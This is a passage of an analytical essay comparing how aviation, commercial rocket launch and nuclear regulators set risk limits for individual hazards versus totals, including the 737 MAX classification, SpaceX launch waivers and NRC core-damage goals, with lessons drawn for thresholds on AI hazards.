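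When conditions are independent and this rare, adding their probabilities barely overstates the total risk. Any real margin therefore has to come from conditions that are safer than their limit, as many probably are. An aircraft with 300 conditions would still meet the original cap if their probabilities averaged a third of the limit.

The number of conditions also depends on how the manufacturer describes them. Vincent notes that for the aircraft as a whole, only a few conditions can lead to catastrophe, such as an unrecoverable loss of control. Each of these can have many causes in different systems. If the manufacturer lists each cause as a separate condition, each gets its own limit of 1 in a billion. This raises the ceiling on the total, just as it does when a regulator splits cyberattack into two hazards.

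Even specialists can forget the count. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor recalled it as perhaps 10 and wasn't sure anyone had written it down. A reply quoted *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye, where the assumed count is "as many as 100". The contributor who recalled 10 also guessed that the limit might now be 10 to 100 times too permissive, because there may be more aircraft of each type, flying for longer, with more equipment that can fail catastrophically.

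### Who checks the total

The regulation applies to each failure condition separately, and in its guidance the FAA doesn't ask manufacturers to add up the probabilities. The agency says its numbers "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". It has kept them because aircraft designed under the whole system of rules, which relies heavily on engineering judgement, have had an acceptable safety record.

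A fleet's accident record can show whether the total risk is too high, but it gives little information about each failure condition's share of it. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. A condition at the limit has about a 7% chance of occurring in that fleet, which fits the FAA's description of an extremely improbable condition as one not anticipated in the life of all aircraft of the type. But 100 such conditions would cause seven or eight accidents on average. If the fleet had 30 accidents due to system failures, investigators would know that the total risk was too high. If one particular condition never occurred, they would learn very little about its probability, because even a condition ten times as likely as the limit allows would have a 47% chance of never occurring.

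Accident records can therefore correct a bad total, but only after people have died. Vincent says that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment stay valid while an aircraft type is in service, although investigators may reopen the assessment after an accident. The FAA has a separate method for estimating the risk from problems that emerge in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that this method needed to build on the failure analyses from certification to account more fully for what contributes to risk.

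The total across aircraft types has no explicit cap either, since each type gets its own allowance. The 2002 draft acknowledges this and argues from experience that the caution in a proper safety assessment "more than compensates" for the accumulated risk.

### Single failures and common causes

A manufacturer normally reaches 1 in a billion by designing the aircraft so that at least two things must go wrong before the failure occurs. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present 1/1,000 of the time, and a second failure has a probability of 1 in a million per hour. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 1 in a billion per hour.

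That multiplication is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose a leaking pipe could disable both components, with a probability of 1 in 10 million per hour. Losing both would then be about 100 times as likely as the limit allows and would use up the original allowance for the whole aircraft. Overlap between separate catastrophes can lower their total probability, but a common cause that disables a system and its backup makes the catastrophe they were meant to prevent more likely.

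The FAA deals with this mainly by banning designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It counts any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a manufacturer can argue that a failure would not occur, but it may not use probabilities to make the case.

To find common causes, manufacturers examine equipment installed close together, outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, and shared errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. The FAA doesn't count a design error as a failure, although an error can cause one. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing may be impossible, manufacturers can control such errors through a disciplined development process. The calculated probability of 1 in a billion therefore relies on a process that is not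 assigned a probability.

Adding a backup can make one failure condition less likely but also add others to the list. The 2002 draft warns that each layer of redundancy brings cost, complexity and a risk of unforeseen failure conditions. Strict limits on hidden faults can also lead to new faults if meeting them requires complicated maintenance between flights, because the work could be rushed. In such cases, the FAA may accept less frequent checks in a proper workshop.

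### Failures in the wrong class

The strict limit protects passengers only from failures that someone has identified and classed as catastrophic. The FAA sets the limit according to severity:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
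| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

If a manufacturer classes a catastrophic condition as hazardous, that condition alone can use the entire original allowance for system failures. If the manufacturer classes it as major, the condition can use 100 times that allowance. The ban on single failures doesn't apply to either class.

This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor made flight-control software called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, because it expected pilots to recognise and counteract it. Under that classification, Boeing could let the software act on a single sensor. US investigators later found that the simulator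 tests behind the classification had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

Assumptions about pilots matter so much because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew, analysts can treat the response as successful. After the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that led the FAA to emphasise in its 2024 guidance that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. The FAA also asks them to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

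Some failures fall outside the limit even when they are classified correctly. Several major failure conditions can be catastrophic in combination, so the FAA asks manufacturers to look for such combinations. Other catastrophic failures, such as engine fragments breaking through the casing, fall under separate rules because, according to the 2002 proposal, holding them to the same requirements would be impractical. Adding up every condition under the 1-in-a-billion limit would still leave these failures out.

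### A share quoted as a total

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post about an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit, quotes 1 in a billion per flight hour as the FAA's threshold for "failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing". It doesn't mention the assumed 100 conditions or the total they share, so a reader could easily mistake the number for a limit on all such failures combined. The post doesn't recommend the number for AI and warns against the analogy, because advanced AI systems are new and general-purpose and have little accident history.

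A joint target of 1 in a billion per hour for all AI hazards together would be 100 times stricter than the total from which that figure was derived, 1 in 10 million per hour. Split equally among four AI hazards, that total would allow each one 1 in 40 million per hour. A limit of 1 in a billion for each hazard would set no total unless the list of hazards were also fixed.

Whether a failure rate per hour is acceptable also depends on the total hours of operation and the harm each failure causes. An aircraft accident usually destroys one aircraft, so regulators can tolerate a small rate per flight hour even though the world's fleet flies many millions of hours. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI system ran continuously for a year, and each copy used aviation's total allowance of 1 in 10 million per hour. The expected number of catastrophes that year would be almost 0.9, which would be intolerable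 if each one could kill thousands of people.

The British regulators assumed 100 failure conditions and replaced the total target with a fixed share for each. An AI regulator with four hazards has less reason to do this, but it has no accident record like the one they started from.

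## Rocket launches: three limits merged into one

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, where it replaced separate limits for each hazard with one limit on their total. This was the opposite of the change in aviation, where regulators replaced a total with a fixed limit for each failure. The launch rules had set separate limits for casualties from falling debris, toxic release, and the pressure wave from an explosion, which can injure people far from the launch site. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) merged these three limits, each 30 expected casualties per million launches, into one limit of 100 per million for all three hazards combined.

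### Why expected casualties add up

Expected casualties are the number of people outside the launch operation whom a launch would kill or seriously injure, averaged over many repetitions. A limit of 30 per million allows one casualty in about 33,000 launches, and a limit of 100 per million allows one in 10,000.

This measure is the expected number of people injured, so it adds up exactly even when the hazards are dependent. Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of exploding near the coast, and an explosion would injure an average of 0.002 people through debris, 0.0005 through blast and 0.0005 through toxic release. The expected casualties are 40, 10 and 10 per million launches, or 60 in total, even though all three hazards come from the same explosion. The only complication is that separate analyses would count a person injured by both debris and blast twice, making the sum slightly too high.

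A limit on expected casualties also limits the chance of hurting anyone, because any accident that hurts someone causes at least one casualty. At 100 expected casualties per million launches, that chance is at most 1 in 10,000 per launch. But the measure treats frequent small accidents the same as rare large ones with the same average toll, so the FAA has separate rules for accidents that could hurt many people at once.

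### How one proposed limit became three

According to the FAA's proposal in the Federal Register (2014), the agency adopted the US Air Force's limit of 30 per million in 1999, for debris alone. In 2000 it proposed the same limit for all three hazards combined, but commenters objected that this was too low. The agency considered a higher combined limit and agreed that assessing the total risk "would be an ideal approach", but it had no historical data to justify a higher number. It also doubted that analysts could add the three risks, because the hazards injure people in different ways and each analysis relied on its own cautious assumptions. In 2006 it set a separate limit of 30 per million for each hazard.

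The FAA had declined to set a total above 30 because it lacked evidence, but its three separate limits together allowed 90.

In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the limit of 30, the Air Force changed to a combined limit of 100. NASA adopted the same number that year.

### A launch that broke one limit but not the total

In December 2015, SpaceX planned to launch a Falcon 9 rocket carrying ORBCOMM-2 satellites from Cape Canaveral. For the first time, it would fly the first stage back to the launch site. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016), printed in the Federal Register, gives the estimated risks.

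| Source of risk | Expected casualties per million launches |
|---|---|
| Debris during ascent and first-stage return | 76 |
| Debris during flight over Europe | 7 |
| Debris from disposal of the upper stage | Under 3 |
| Toxic release and blast | Close to 0 |
| Total | About 86 |

Debris risk was nearly three times its limit of 30, although the total risk from debris, toxic release and blast was below the 90 that the three limits allowed together. A launch with a risk of 30 from each hazard would have been legal, but slightly more dangerous. SpaceX had almost all of its allowance for toxic release and blast left, but couldn't use it for debris.

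The FAA waived the debris limit on condition that the total stayed within 100, and kept the limits of 30 for the other two hazards. Route-planning software does something similar when it moves unused risk to the requirement that needs it.

Giving debris a larger fixed share would not have solved the problem for every launch. The FAA's *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch* (2013) had let SpaceX exceed the blast limit, again with a total of 100. To permit both launches, a fixed division would have needed at least 86 for debris and more than 30 for blast, which add up to more than 100. A combined limit could permit both because the FAA didn't have to predict which hazard would dominate.

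### The agency's reasons and the savings

The FAA made the 2016 change mainly because the Air Force and NASA had both adopted a limit of 100. By law, the agency may regulate private launches only as far as safety requires, and it saw no reason to hold companies to a stricter limit than the government's own. The old limits had also obstructed NASA's plans to buy commercial flights to the International Space Station.

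None of the nine commenters on the proposal opposed adding the three hazards together, but they disagreed about what the limit should be. Blue Origin asked for 1,000 per million, because government launch sites had granted waivers up to that level for some non-commercial reentries. The FAA replied that an ordinary limit should be stricter than what a regulator might accept in unusual circumstances.

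The safety record could not settle the question, because even if each of the Air Force's 5,000 launches had carried a risk of 149 per million, there would have been at least a 47% chance of no casualties. The FAA denied relying on the success of a small number of past launches. But elsewhere in the same rule, it says that commercial experience supports the new limits and notes that at least four launches had exceeded the old limits without harming anyone.

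The FAA estimated that the change would save $8.3 million to $16.7 million between 2016 and 2025 because companies would request 38 fewer waivers. Each request would have cost a company $137,000 to $195,000 to prepare and the FAA $81,000 to $244,000 to process. The FAA expected further savings from fewer delayed launches but lacked the data to estimate them.

These amounts are small for the space industry but large compared with the risk. If all 38 launches had a risk of 149 per million, they would cause about 0.006 casualties in total on average, or $57,000 at an assumed cost of $10 million per casualty. The FAA would probably have approved many of these launches anyway, so the separate limits mostly added administrative work.

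### A limit of 100 that allows 149

The FAA wrote the new limit as 1 × 10⁻⁴, with one significant digit. It confirms that an estimate of 149 per million rounds down to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and passes. The ceiling on the total therefore rose by about two thirds, from 90 to 149 per million. Without the rounding, it would have risen by a ninth, to 100.

ACTA, a company that had developed software for analysing launch risk, supported a limit of around 100 but objected to the rounding. It called the difference between 100 and 149 "real and significant" and said that the FAA was exceeding Air Force and NASA practice by 50%.

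The FAA replied that the estimates were too rough for that difference to be meaningful. For the Delta II, which had failed nine times in 227 launches, accepted methods gave failure probabilities from under 2% to over 4%. For a new rocket with two successes and no failures, one standard method gave 28%, with about a 20% chance that the true value was at least twice as high. Any error in the failure probability changes the casualty estimate in the same proportion.

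This shows that the estimates are rough, but it doesn't show that the FAA should round in the operator's favour. A cutoff between 149 and 150 relies on the same false precision as one between 100 and 101. ACTA had suggested a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which would have put the cutoff at 95. The FAA answered that this implied too many significant digits, although 9 × 10⁻⁵ has only one, like the FAA's own limit. A regulator who wanted to be confident that the true risk was below 100 would set the cutoff for estimates lower than 100 to allow for error.

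The rounding could also affect what operators do. The estimate for the ORBCOMM-2 launch was 118 before SpaceX agreed to clear visitors, press and other non-essential people from the base, which lowered it to 86. Under the 2016 rule, 118 would have met the FAA's collective limit without an evacuation, and only the Air Force's limit of 100 would have required one.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which shares its title with the OECD's blog post, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write that the overall limit "remained about the same", since three times 30 is close to 100. That is true of the numbers as written, but it leaves out the rounding and applies only to launches that spread their risk evenly over the three hazards. The example still supports their argument that a limit covering fewer scenarios should be stricter.

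| Mission | Old ceiling | New ceiling as written | New ceiling with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch with equal risk from each hazard | 90 | 100 | 149 |
| Launch with debris risk only | 30 | 100 | 149 |
| Launch and reentry with debris risk only | 30 | 200 | 298 |

### Launch and reentry as two budgets

The last row of the table shows another change in the 2016 rule. Previously, a spacecraft that returned to Earth had a single debris limit of 30 for launch and reentry combined. The FAA had rejected separate limits because they would have allowed a total of 60. In 2010, SpaceX launched and recovered its first such spacecraft under a waiver, with a combined risk of 47. The agency reasoned that the risk from each phase was below 30, and that the phases were separate events because SpaceX would check the spacecraft's condition in orbit before deciding to bring it down. The 2016 rule set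 separate budgets of 100 for launch and 100 for reentry for all spacecraft that return from orbit.

The check in orbit gives the operator a chance to prevent a dangerous reentry, but the public's total exposure can still reach 200 because expected casualties add across phases just as they do across hazards.

The total also depends on where each phase begins and ends. For a test flight of NASA's Orion capsule, the FAA's *Office of Commercial Space Transportation; Amended Waiver for Launch and Mission Risk* (2014) records an initial estimate of 164 for launch debris and less than 1 for reentry, when the combined limit was 30. The agency eventually authorised up to 218. It later said this calculation had wrongly included planned impacts after the rocket reached orbit.

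Neither budget covers the risk that a spacecraft fails its check, stays in orbit and eventually falls at random. ACTA raised this possibility, and the FAA agreed that it didn't regulate the risk, because the law let it license only deliberate reentries.

This gap helps explain the waiver that the FAA granted for SpaceX's Starship in July 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Starship's test flights stopped just short of orbit so that the vehicle would still come down in the Indian Ocean if its engines failed to restart. Because the flights never reached orbit, the rules set a single limit of 100 for the whole trip. SpaceX asked for 200, with no more than 100 before the upper stage's first engine cutoff and no more than 100 after it.

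The FAA agreed because the flight resembled an orbital mission, which would have had two budgets. It also found that a random reentry from orbit would carry 40 to 50 times the limit of 100 per million. If that figure assumes that Starship is already stranded, even a 2% chance of stranding would add 80 to 100 per million. The original rules therefore gave the smaller budget to the flight path that avoided this danger. The waiver corrected that but doubled the permitted risk by reclassifying one flight as two phases.

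### Limits for each person

A collective limit doesn't control how the risk is divided among people. A launch could meet a limit of 100 per million by exposing a hundred people to a risk of 1 in a million each, or one person to a risk of 1 in 10,000. The FAA therefore also limits the risk to any one member of the public to 1 in a million per launch. That limit wouldn't be enough alone, since a launch that exposed a million people to that risk would hurt one person on average.

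In 2016 the FAA kept the individual limits unchanged. XCOR, a company developing suborbital spacecraft, noted that operators can protect one person more easily than a whole population, and that the FAA had never waived an individual limit. Orbital Sciences wanted a looser limit based on the highest risk anyone had faced in past launches. The FAA replied that few government launches had exposed anyone to a risk above 1 in a million. It added that the lack of casualties in only a few thousand US launches was to be expected at that level of risk.

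For expendable rockets, the individual limit of 1 in a million then applied to each of the three hazards separately, so one person could face a total risk of up to 3 in a million from a single launch. The current rules (Part 450) apply that limit to the three hazards combined, according to *Safety criteria*, the regulation's online text in the eCFR. The merger therefore cut the maximum individual risk by two thirds, although it raised the maximum collective risk.

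An AI regulator that merged separate limits on expected harm into one would need a common unit. The FAA can add the expected harm from debris to that from toxic gas because it counts injured people in both cases, but adding deaths from a biological attack to financial losses from a cyberattack would require putting a monetary value on a life.

### The current rules

Part 450 took effect in March 2021 and has governed all launch and reentry licensing since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026). The collective limit is still 1 × 10⁻⁴ for launch, with a separate 1 × 10⁻⁴ for reentry. An operator disposing of a rocket stage from orbit must either aim for a broad ocean area or meet the reentry limits, which creates a third budget of 1 × 10⁻⁴. People working at neighbouring launch sites have a separate collective limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and an individual limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵. The FAA decides case by case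 how to treat hazards other than debris, toxic release and blast.

For accidents that could hurt many people, Part 450 also requires an operator to be able to abort the flight, show that the vehicle is reliable enough, or keep expected casualties to 0.001 or less for each reasonably foreseeable failure. That figure is calculated assuming the failure happens, however unlikely it is.

An August 2025 executive order told the Secretary of Transportation to reconsider Part 450. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, an advisory committee, has since asked the FAA to keep reviewing its limits, and in a March 2026 report it recommended regulating "only to the extent that safety requires". In November the FAA proposed three changes to the rules on high-consequence accidents (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). None would alter the collective limit.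 *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a broader overhaul of licensing will follow in 2027.

Some operators had calculated expected casualties separately for flights that they abort and flights that stray off course, and compared each figure with a limit of 0.01. In one of the November proposals, the FAA wants to replace the two figures with a single weighted average for each type of failure. Suppose 90% of failures of one type end in an abort with 0.002 expected casualties, and the other 10% end off course with 0.05. The average is 0.0068, which is below the limit, although the off-course figure alone is five times the limit.

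All these budgets apply to each launch separately. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, reports that Elon Musk hopes to launch Starship as many as 10,000 times a year by 2030. A limit of 100 expected casualties per million launches would then allow one expected casualty a year, and a limit of 200 per million would allow two.

For aircraft, the FAA did have a limit that covered all launches together. It allowed no more than 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months to fly through the outer parts of the zones where debris might fall. The agency calculated that this cap gave 95% confidence of no fatal accident in 80 years. That is consistent with a risk of 1 in 10 million per flight, at which 6,412 flights a year for 80 years would cause about 0.05 accidents on average. The FAA removed the cap in June 2026. It still keeps aircraft out of the most dangerous areas,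 but the number allowed through the outer areas can now grow with the number of launches.

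## Nuclear power: adding up risks known with unequal confidence

Nuclear regulators start from a limit on the total risk from all hazards, as the FAA does in its current launch rules. That total is harder to estimate for a reactor than for a launch, because engineers understand some of a reactor's hazards much better than others. They have decades of records on pumps and valves but almost none on reactors in severe earthquakes, and they often fill the gaps with deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

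### From deaths to damaged reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history of the policy, gives the two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
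- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Both objectives cover every kind of reactor accident at once. For new types of reactor, the NRC has endorsed an industry method that sets the objectives at 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for cancer.

To check these objectives directly, an operator would have to model the escape of radioactivity, the weather, the evacuation and the health effects. The NRC's advisory committee considered it impractical to rely on the objectives alone for individual plants. The agency therefore uses two working limits on earlier stages of an accident. Core damage, meaning severe overheating of the reactor's fuel, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactivity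 before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 years of reactor operation.

If large early releases are that rare, a plant meets the prompt-death objective as long as each release has at most a 5% chance of killing an average neighbour. The NRC's staff chose 1 in 100,000 because existing risk studies suggested that it would satisfy the objective without being overly cautious.

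The 1986 policy had proposed a much stricter limit of 1 in a million for a "large release", but didn't define the term. This limit was supposed to stand in for the health objectives, and in 1990 the commissioners believed that it was within a factor of ten of them. In 1993 their staff found that it was several orders of magnitude stricter under any definition of the term. Using it would have replaced the objectives with a far tighter policy, and the NRC dropped the attempt to define a large release.

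Anyone who borrows the figure of 1 in 10,000 for AI should note that it limits damage to a reactor, not deaths.

The NRC mainly applies the working limits when an operator wants to change a plant. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers both the increase in risk and the total risk.

| Increase in yearly core damage frequency | NRC's normal response |
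|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Doesn't consider it |

The figures for large early release are a tenth as large. A hundred changes that each added just under 1 in a million could use up the core damage limit, so the NRC also considers the cumulative effect of earlier changes.

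In 1985 the advisory committee also supported the principle that no single major issue should account for more than about 10% of any objective. This would combine a joint target with a limit on each hazard, so that one poorly understood hazard could not use up the whole risk budget.

### The British bands

The British scheme came out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. In 1986 the inquiry recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1988) did so. Under the scheme, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

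The American objectives are close to the lower British figure. The upper British figure is 200 times the American objective for prompt death, but it is the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, whereas the American number is a goal.

Britain's current regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also has targets for single faults, which its guidance quotes from its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). A fault that happens more than once in 1,000 years should give a person off the site a dose of no more than 1 millisievert, which is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. The target is 10 millisieverts for faults that happen between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for rarer ones. Like the limit for each aircraft failure condition, these targets don't cap the total risk from all faults.

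### Adding up the hazards

To estimate how often core damage will occur, analysts list the events that could disturb a plant. They multiply the frequency of each event by the probability that the safety systems then fail to cool the core, and add up the results. The NRC's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, lists 43 hazards to consider, including earthquakes, mussels that block a water intake, and falling satellites. It warns that there may be others. Analysts can drop a hazard that is impossible at the site, such as an avalanche in a desert, or one that remains negligible even under pessimistic assumptions.

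*NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) reports results for a US site with two nearly identical reactors. It estimates that each reactor's core damage frequency from all hazards is 125 per million years of operation. That is above the NRC's limit of 100, although the main results describe the plant as it was in 2012, before it added portable emergency equipment. The paper also breaks down the accidents that would damage both reactors.

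| Cause | Accidents damaging both reactors, per million years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 6.9 | 53% |
| Loss of service water, which cools equipment | 3.2 | 25% |
| Loss of outside power | 1.8 | 14% |
| High winds | 0.8 | 6% |
| Fires | 0.3 | 2% |
| Total | 13.0 | 100% |

Their list of events that could damage both reactors includes no floods.

A rare event can add more to the total risk of damage to both cores than a common one. The regional grid fails about once in 160 years, but only about 1 in 6,000 of those failures would damage both cores. Both reactors lose their service water about once in 29,000 years, but about 9% of those losses would damage both cores. Loss of service water therefore adds about three times as much to the total as grid failure.

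Earthquakes with ground acceleration between 0.7 and 1.5 times gravity make the largest contribution to the total, 43%, but the estimate for them is based on the least experience. Cooper and Kuritzky expect one at the site about once in 50,000 years.

The NRC says that adding the contributions is mathematically correct because the hazards are independent. But frequencies, like expected casualties, can be added even when the hazards aren't independent. If an earthquake starts a fire, though, analysts must count that event under only one of the two hazards.

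### A realistic estimate plus a pessimistic one

The sum can be mathematically correct and still mislead. NRC guidance says that estimates for fires, external hazards and periods when the reactor is shut down can be much more pessimistic than those for internal faults. Some fire studies leave out the equipment that would put the fire out. Others assume that certain safety systems won't work, so that analysts don't have to trace every cable a fire could burn through. Analysts also estimate minor hazards only closely enough to show that they are minor.

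Suppose a plant has a limit of 100 core damage events per million years. Analysts realistically estimate 40 from internal faults. They estimate 70 from fires using pessimistic assumptions, although a realistic figure would be 25. The two estimates add up to 110, which exceeds the limit, while the realistic total is 65. The operator might also spend money on reducing fire risk when reducing internal faults would help more. Halving the fire risk would appear to remove 35 events per million years, compared with 20 for halving internal faults, but it would actually remove only 12.5.

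The NRC still wants operators to add such estimates. It asks them to show each hazard's contribution beside the total so that decision-makers can see which estimates are pessimistic. If the total exceeds the limit only because an estimate is pessimistic, the operator can replace it with a more detailed one.

This gives operators a reason to refine estimates that are too high but not those that are too low. If they stop as soon as the total passes, the remaining errors will tend to understate the risk. The NRC partly guards against this by asking operators to test reasonable alternative assumptions that would make the result worse.

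### Stacked caution

Caution also builds up when analysts add a safety margin to every hazard. Suppose they have four estimates with independent errors. Each is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, in any unit of risk. A cautious regulator might use the 95th percentile, which the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding. For each hazard this is

1 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 1.82

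and the four together come to 7.3. The total, however, has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of only 0.5 × √4 = 1, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. Its 95th percentile is

4 + 1.645 × 1 = 5.6

The stacked figure is 29% higher, and the true total has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding it. With a limit of 6, the plant would fail if the regulator added up four cautious figures but pass if it asked for 95% confidence in the total.

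The difference shrinks if the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, for instance because they all rely on the same uncertain failure rate.

| Correlation between the errors | 95th percentile of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 7.3 |

Uncertainty about a shared failure rate also raises the average risk when an accident requires two failures. Suppose two identical pumps each have an average failure probability of 1 in 1,000, with an equally large standard deviation because the true rate is poorly known. The average chance that both fail is 2 in a million, twice what multiplying the two averages gives, because if one pump is worse than expected, so is the other. The NRC asks operators to account for this effect unless they can show that it doesn't matter.

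With other distributions, adding up 95th percentiles can understate the risk. Suppose each of four hazards has a 96% chance of posing a risk of 1 and a 4% chance of posing a risk of 20. The 95th percentile is 1 for each hazard, so the sum is 4. But there is a 15% chance that at least one hazard poses a risk of 20, and the 95th percentile of the total is 23. The risk from a poorly understood hazard may well follow a distribution more like this one than a normal one. A developer who adds a margin to each AI hazard separately, as the EU's AI rules call for, could therefore be either too cautious or not cautious enough.

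Averages avoid both problems. In this example the average is 1.76 for each hazard and 7.04 for the total, whether or not the errors are related. The NRC compares averages with its limits. But an average includes only the errors analysts have thought to allow for. If analysts gave each hazard a 1% chance of having a risk of 20, instead of 4%, the average total would fall to 4.76.

### Several reactors on one site

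In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Three of its six reactors melted down. If the three reactors' chances of core damage that year had been independent and 1 in 10,000 each, the chance of all three melting down would have been 1 in a trillion.

Risk studies had usually covered one reactor at a time. Cooper and Kuritzky mention an early exception, a 1983 study of two reactors at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, although the owners never built the second. A major 1990 NRC study of five plants left out accidents involving several reactors at once and accidents in spent fuel pools.

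For their two-reactor site, Cooper and Kuritzky first looked for events that could affect both reactors. They then looked for shared equipment, identical components that might fail for the same reason, and operator actions that might fail at both. Because they had little data on such shared failures, they mostly used standard values they considered pessimistic. For example, if one reactor had lost a group of similar components to a common cause, they usually assumed a 20% chance that the other would lose its group too. For the strongest earthquakes, they assumed the same structures would fail at both reactors.

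The estimate of 13 double accidents per million years is about a tenth of the core damage frequency of one reactor, but about 800 times what it would be if the reactors were independent. Adding the two reactors' separate frequencies gives 250 per million years. This counts double accidents twice, so subtracting 13 leaves 237 accidents that damage at least one reactor. The sum is only about 5% too high, but it does not show how much more likely double accidents are than independence would suggest.

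Overlap lowers the chance of at least one accident, as in the stolen-weights example. If Cooper and Kuritzky were too pessimistic about shared failures, their 13 is too high but the 237 is too low, so an assumption that is cautious for one target can be optimistic for another.

The NRC's core damage limit applies to each reactor, so a site with six reactors could expose the same neighbours to a total core damage risk of up to 6 in 10,000 a year.

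Common causes also make the accident record harder to interpret. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 7,000 if Fukushima counts as a single event. Both rates exceed the American limit, but only one of these accidents happened in the US, and there have been too few to estimate a rate precisely.

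### What nobody modelled

A sum over hazards leaves out any hazard that nobody has analysed. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, objected that risk studies covered only core damage and left out spent fuel. It also compared Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. An accident at Watts Bar was first estimated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah, but later only twice as likely. The group added that a backup shutdown system in General Electric plants had proved much less reliable than claimed in the studies.

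The NRC's recent study of the two-reactor site does include spent fuel, but other gaps are harder to close. The NRC says analysts can't yet calculate how the quality of management affects a plant's risk. According to the NRC's history, the 1983 version of the safety goals left out sabotage because there was no basis for measuring the risk. The commissioners promised to do everything necessary to keep that risk very low, but gave no number. Two of the four AI hazards in the earlier examples, biological attack and cyberattack, are also deliberate acts.

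British risk totals can also be incomplete. In a safety report for the UK EPR, the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point, EDF Energy compared the estimated risk to the public with the British targets. The estimate excluded earthquakes, which EDF Energy handled separately by assessing the plant's safety margin against them, and some sources of radioactivity that its risk model did not yet cover. Earthquakes in Britain are usually weak, so leaving them out may have made little difference.

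The American goals count deaths but not contaminated land, although the Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. In 2000 the NRC's staff considered a goal for land contamination but advised against it because the consequences were too hard to predict. After Fukushima, the commissioners decided to update their cost-benefit guidance and left the goals unchanged.

The NRC accepts that nobody can reliably estimate the risk from hazards left out of the analysis. An operator can extend the analysis to cover them, work to a stricter limit, or argue that they wouldn't affect the decision. The closer the calculated total is to the limit, the stronger that argument has to be.

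The agency deals with this mainly by not relying on the total alone. NRC guidance calls the numerical results "one input into the decisionmaking" and describes the boundaries between its risk categories as intentionally blurry. The agency can reject a change that meets the numerical limits if it weakens defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection between the fuel and the public. Operators must keep backup systems independent and varied, protect them against common causes of failure, and avoid relying too heavily on procedures where equipment could do the job.

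In 1990 the NRC approved a numerical target for one of these layers in a group of new reactor designs. The containment, the strong building around the reactor, should fail in no more than 1 in 10 core damage accidents. Together with the core damage limit of 1 in 10,000, this gives at most 1 in 100,000 for core damage followed by containment failure. A designer could reach the same figure by making core damage ten times rarer and leaving out the containment, possibly at lower cost, but safety would then depend entirely on the core damage estimate being right. The separate target limits that flexibility in order to protect against accidents missing from the estimate. It provides that protection only if the accident doesn't also disable the containment. A single event can disable several safeguards at once, as at Fukushima, where one wave disabled most of the backup generators.

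## European AI rules: each risk and the overall risk must be acceptable

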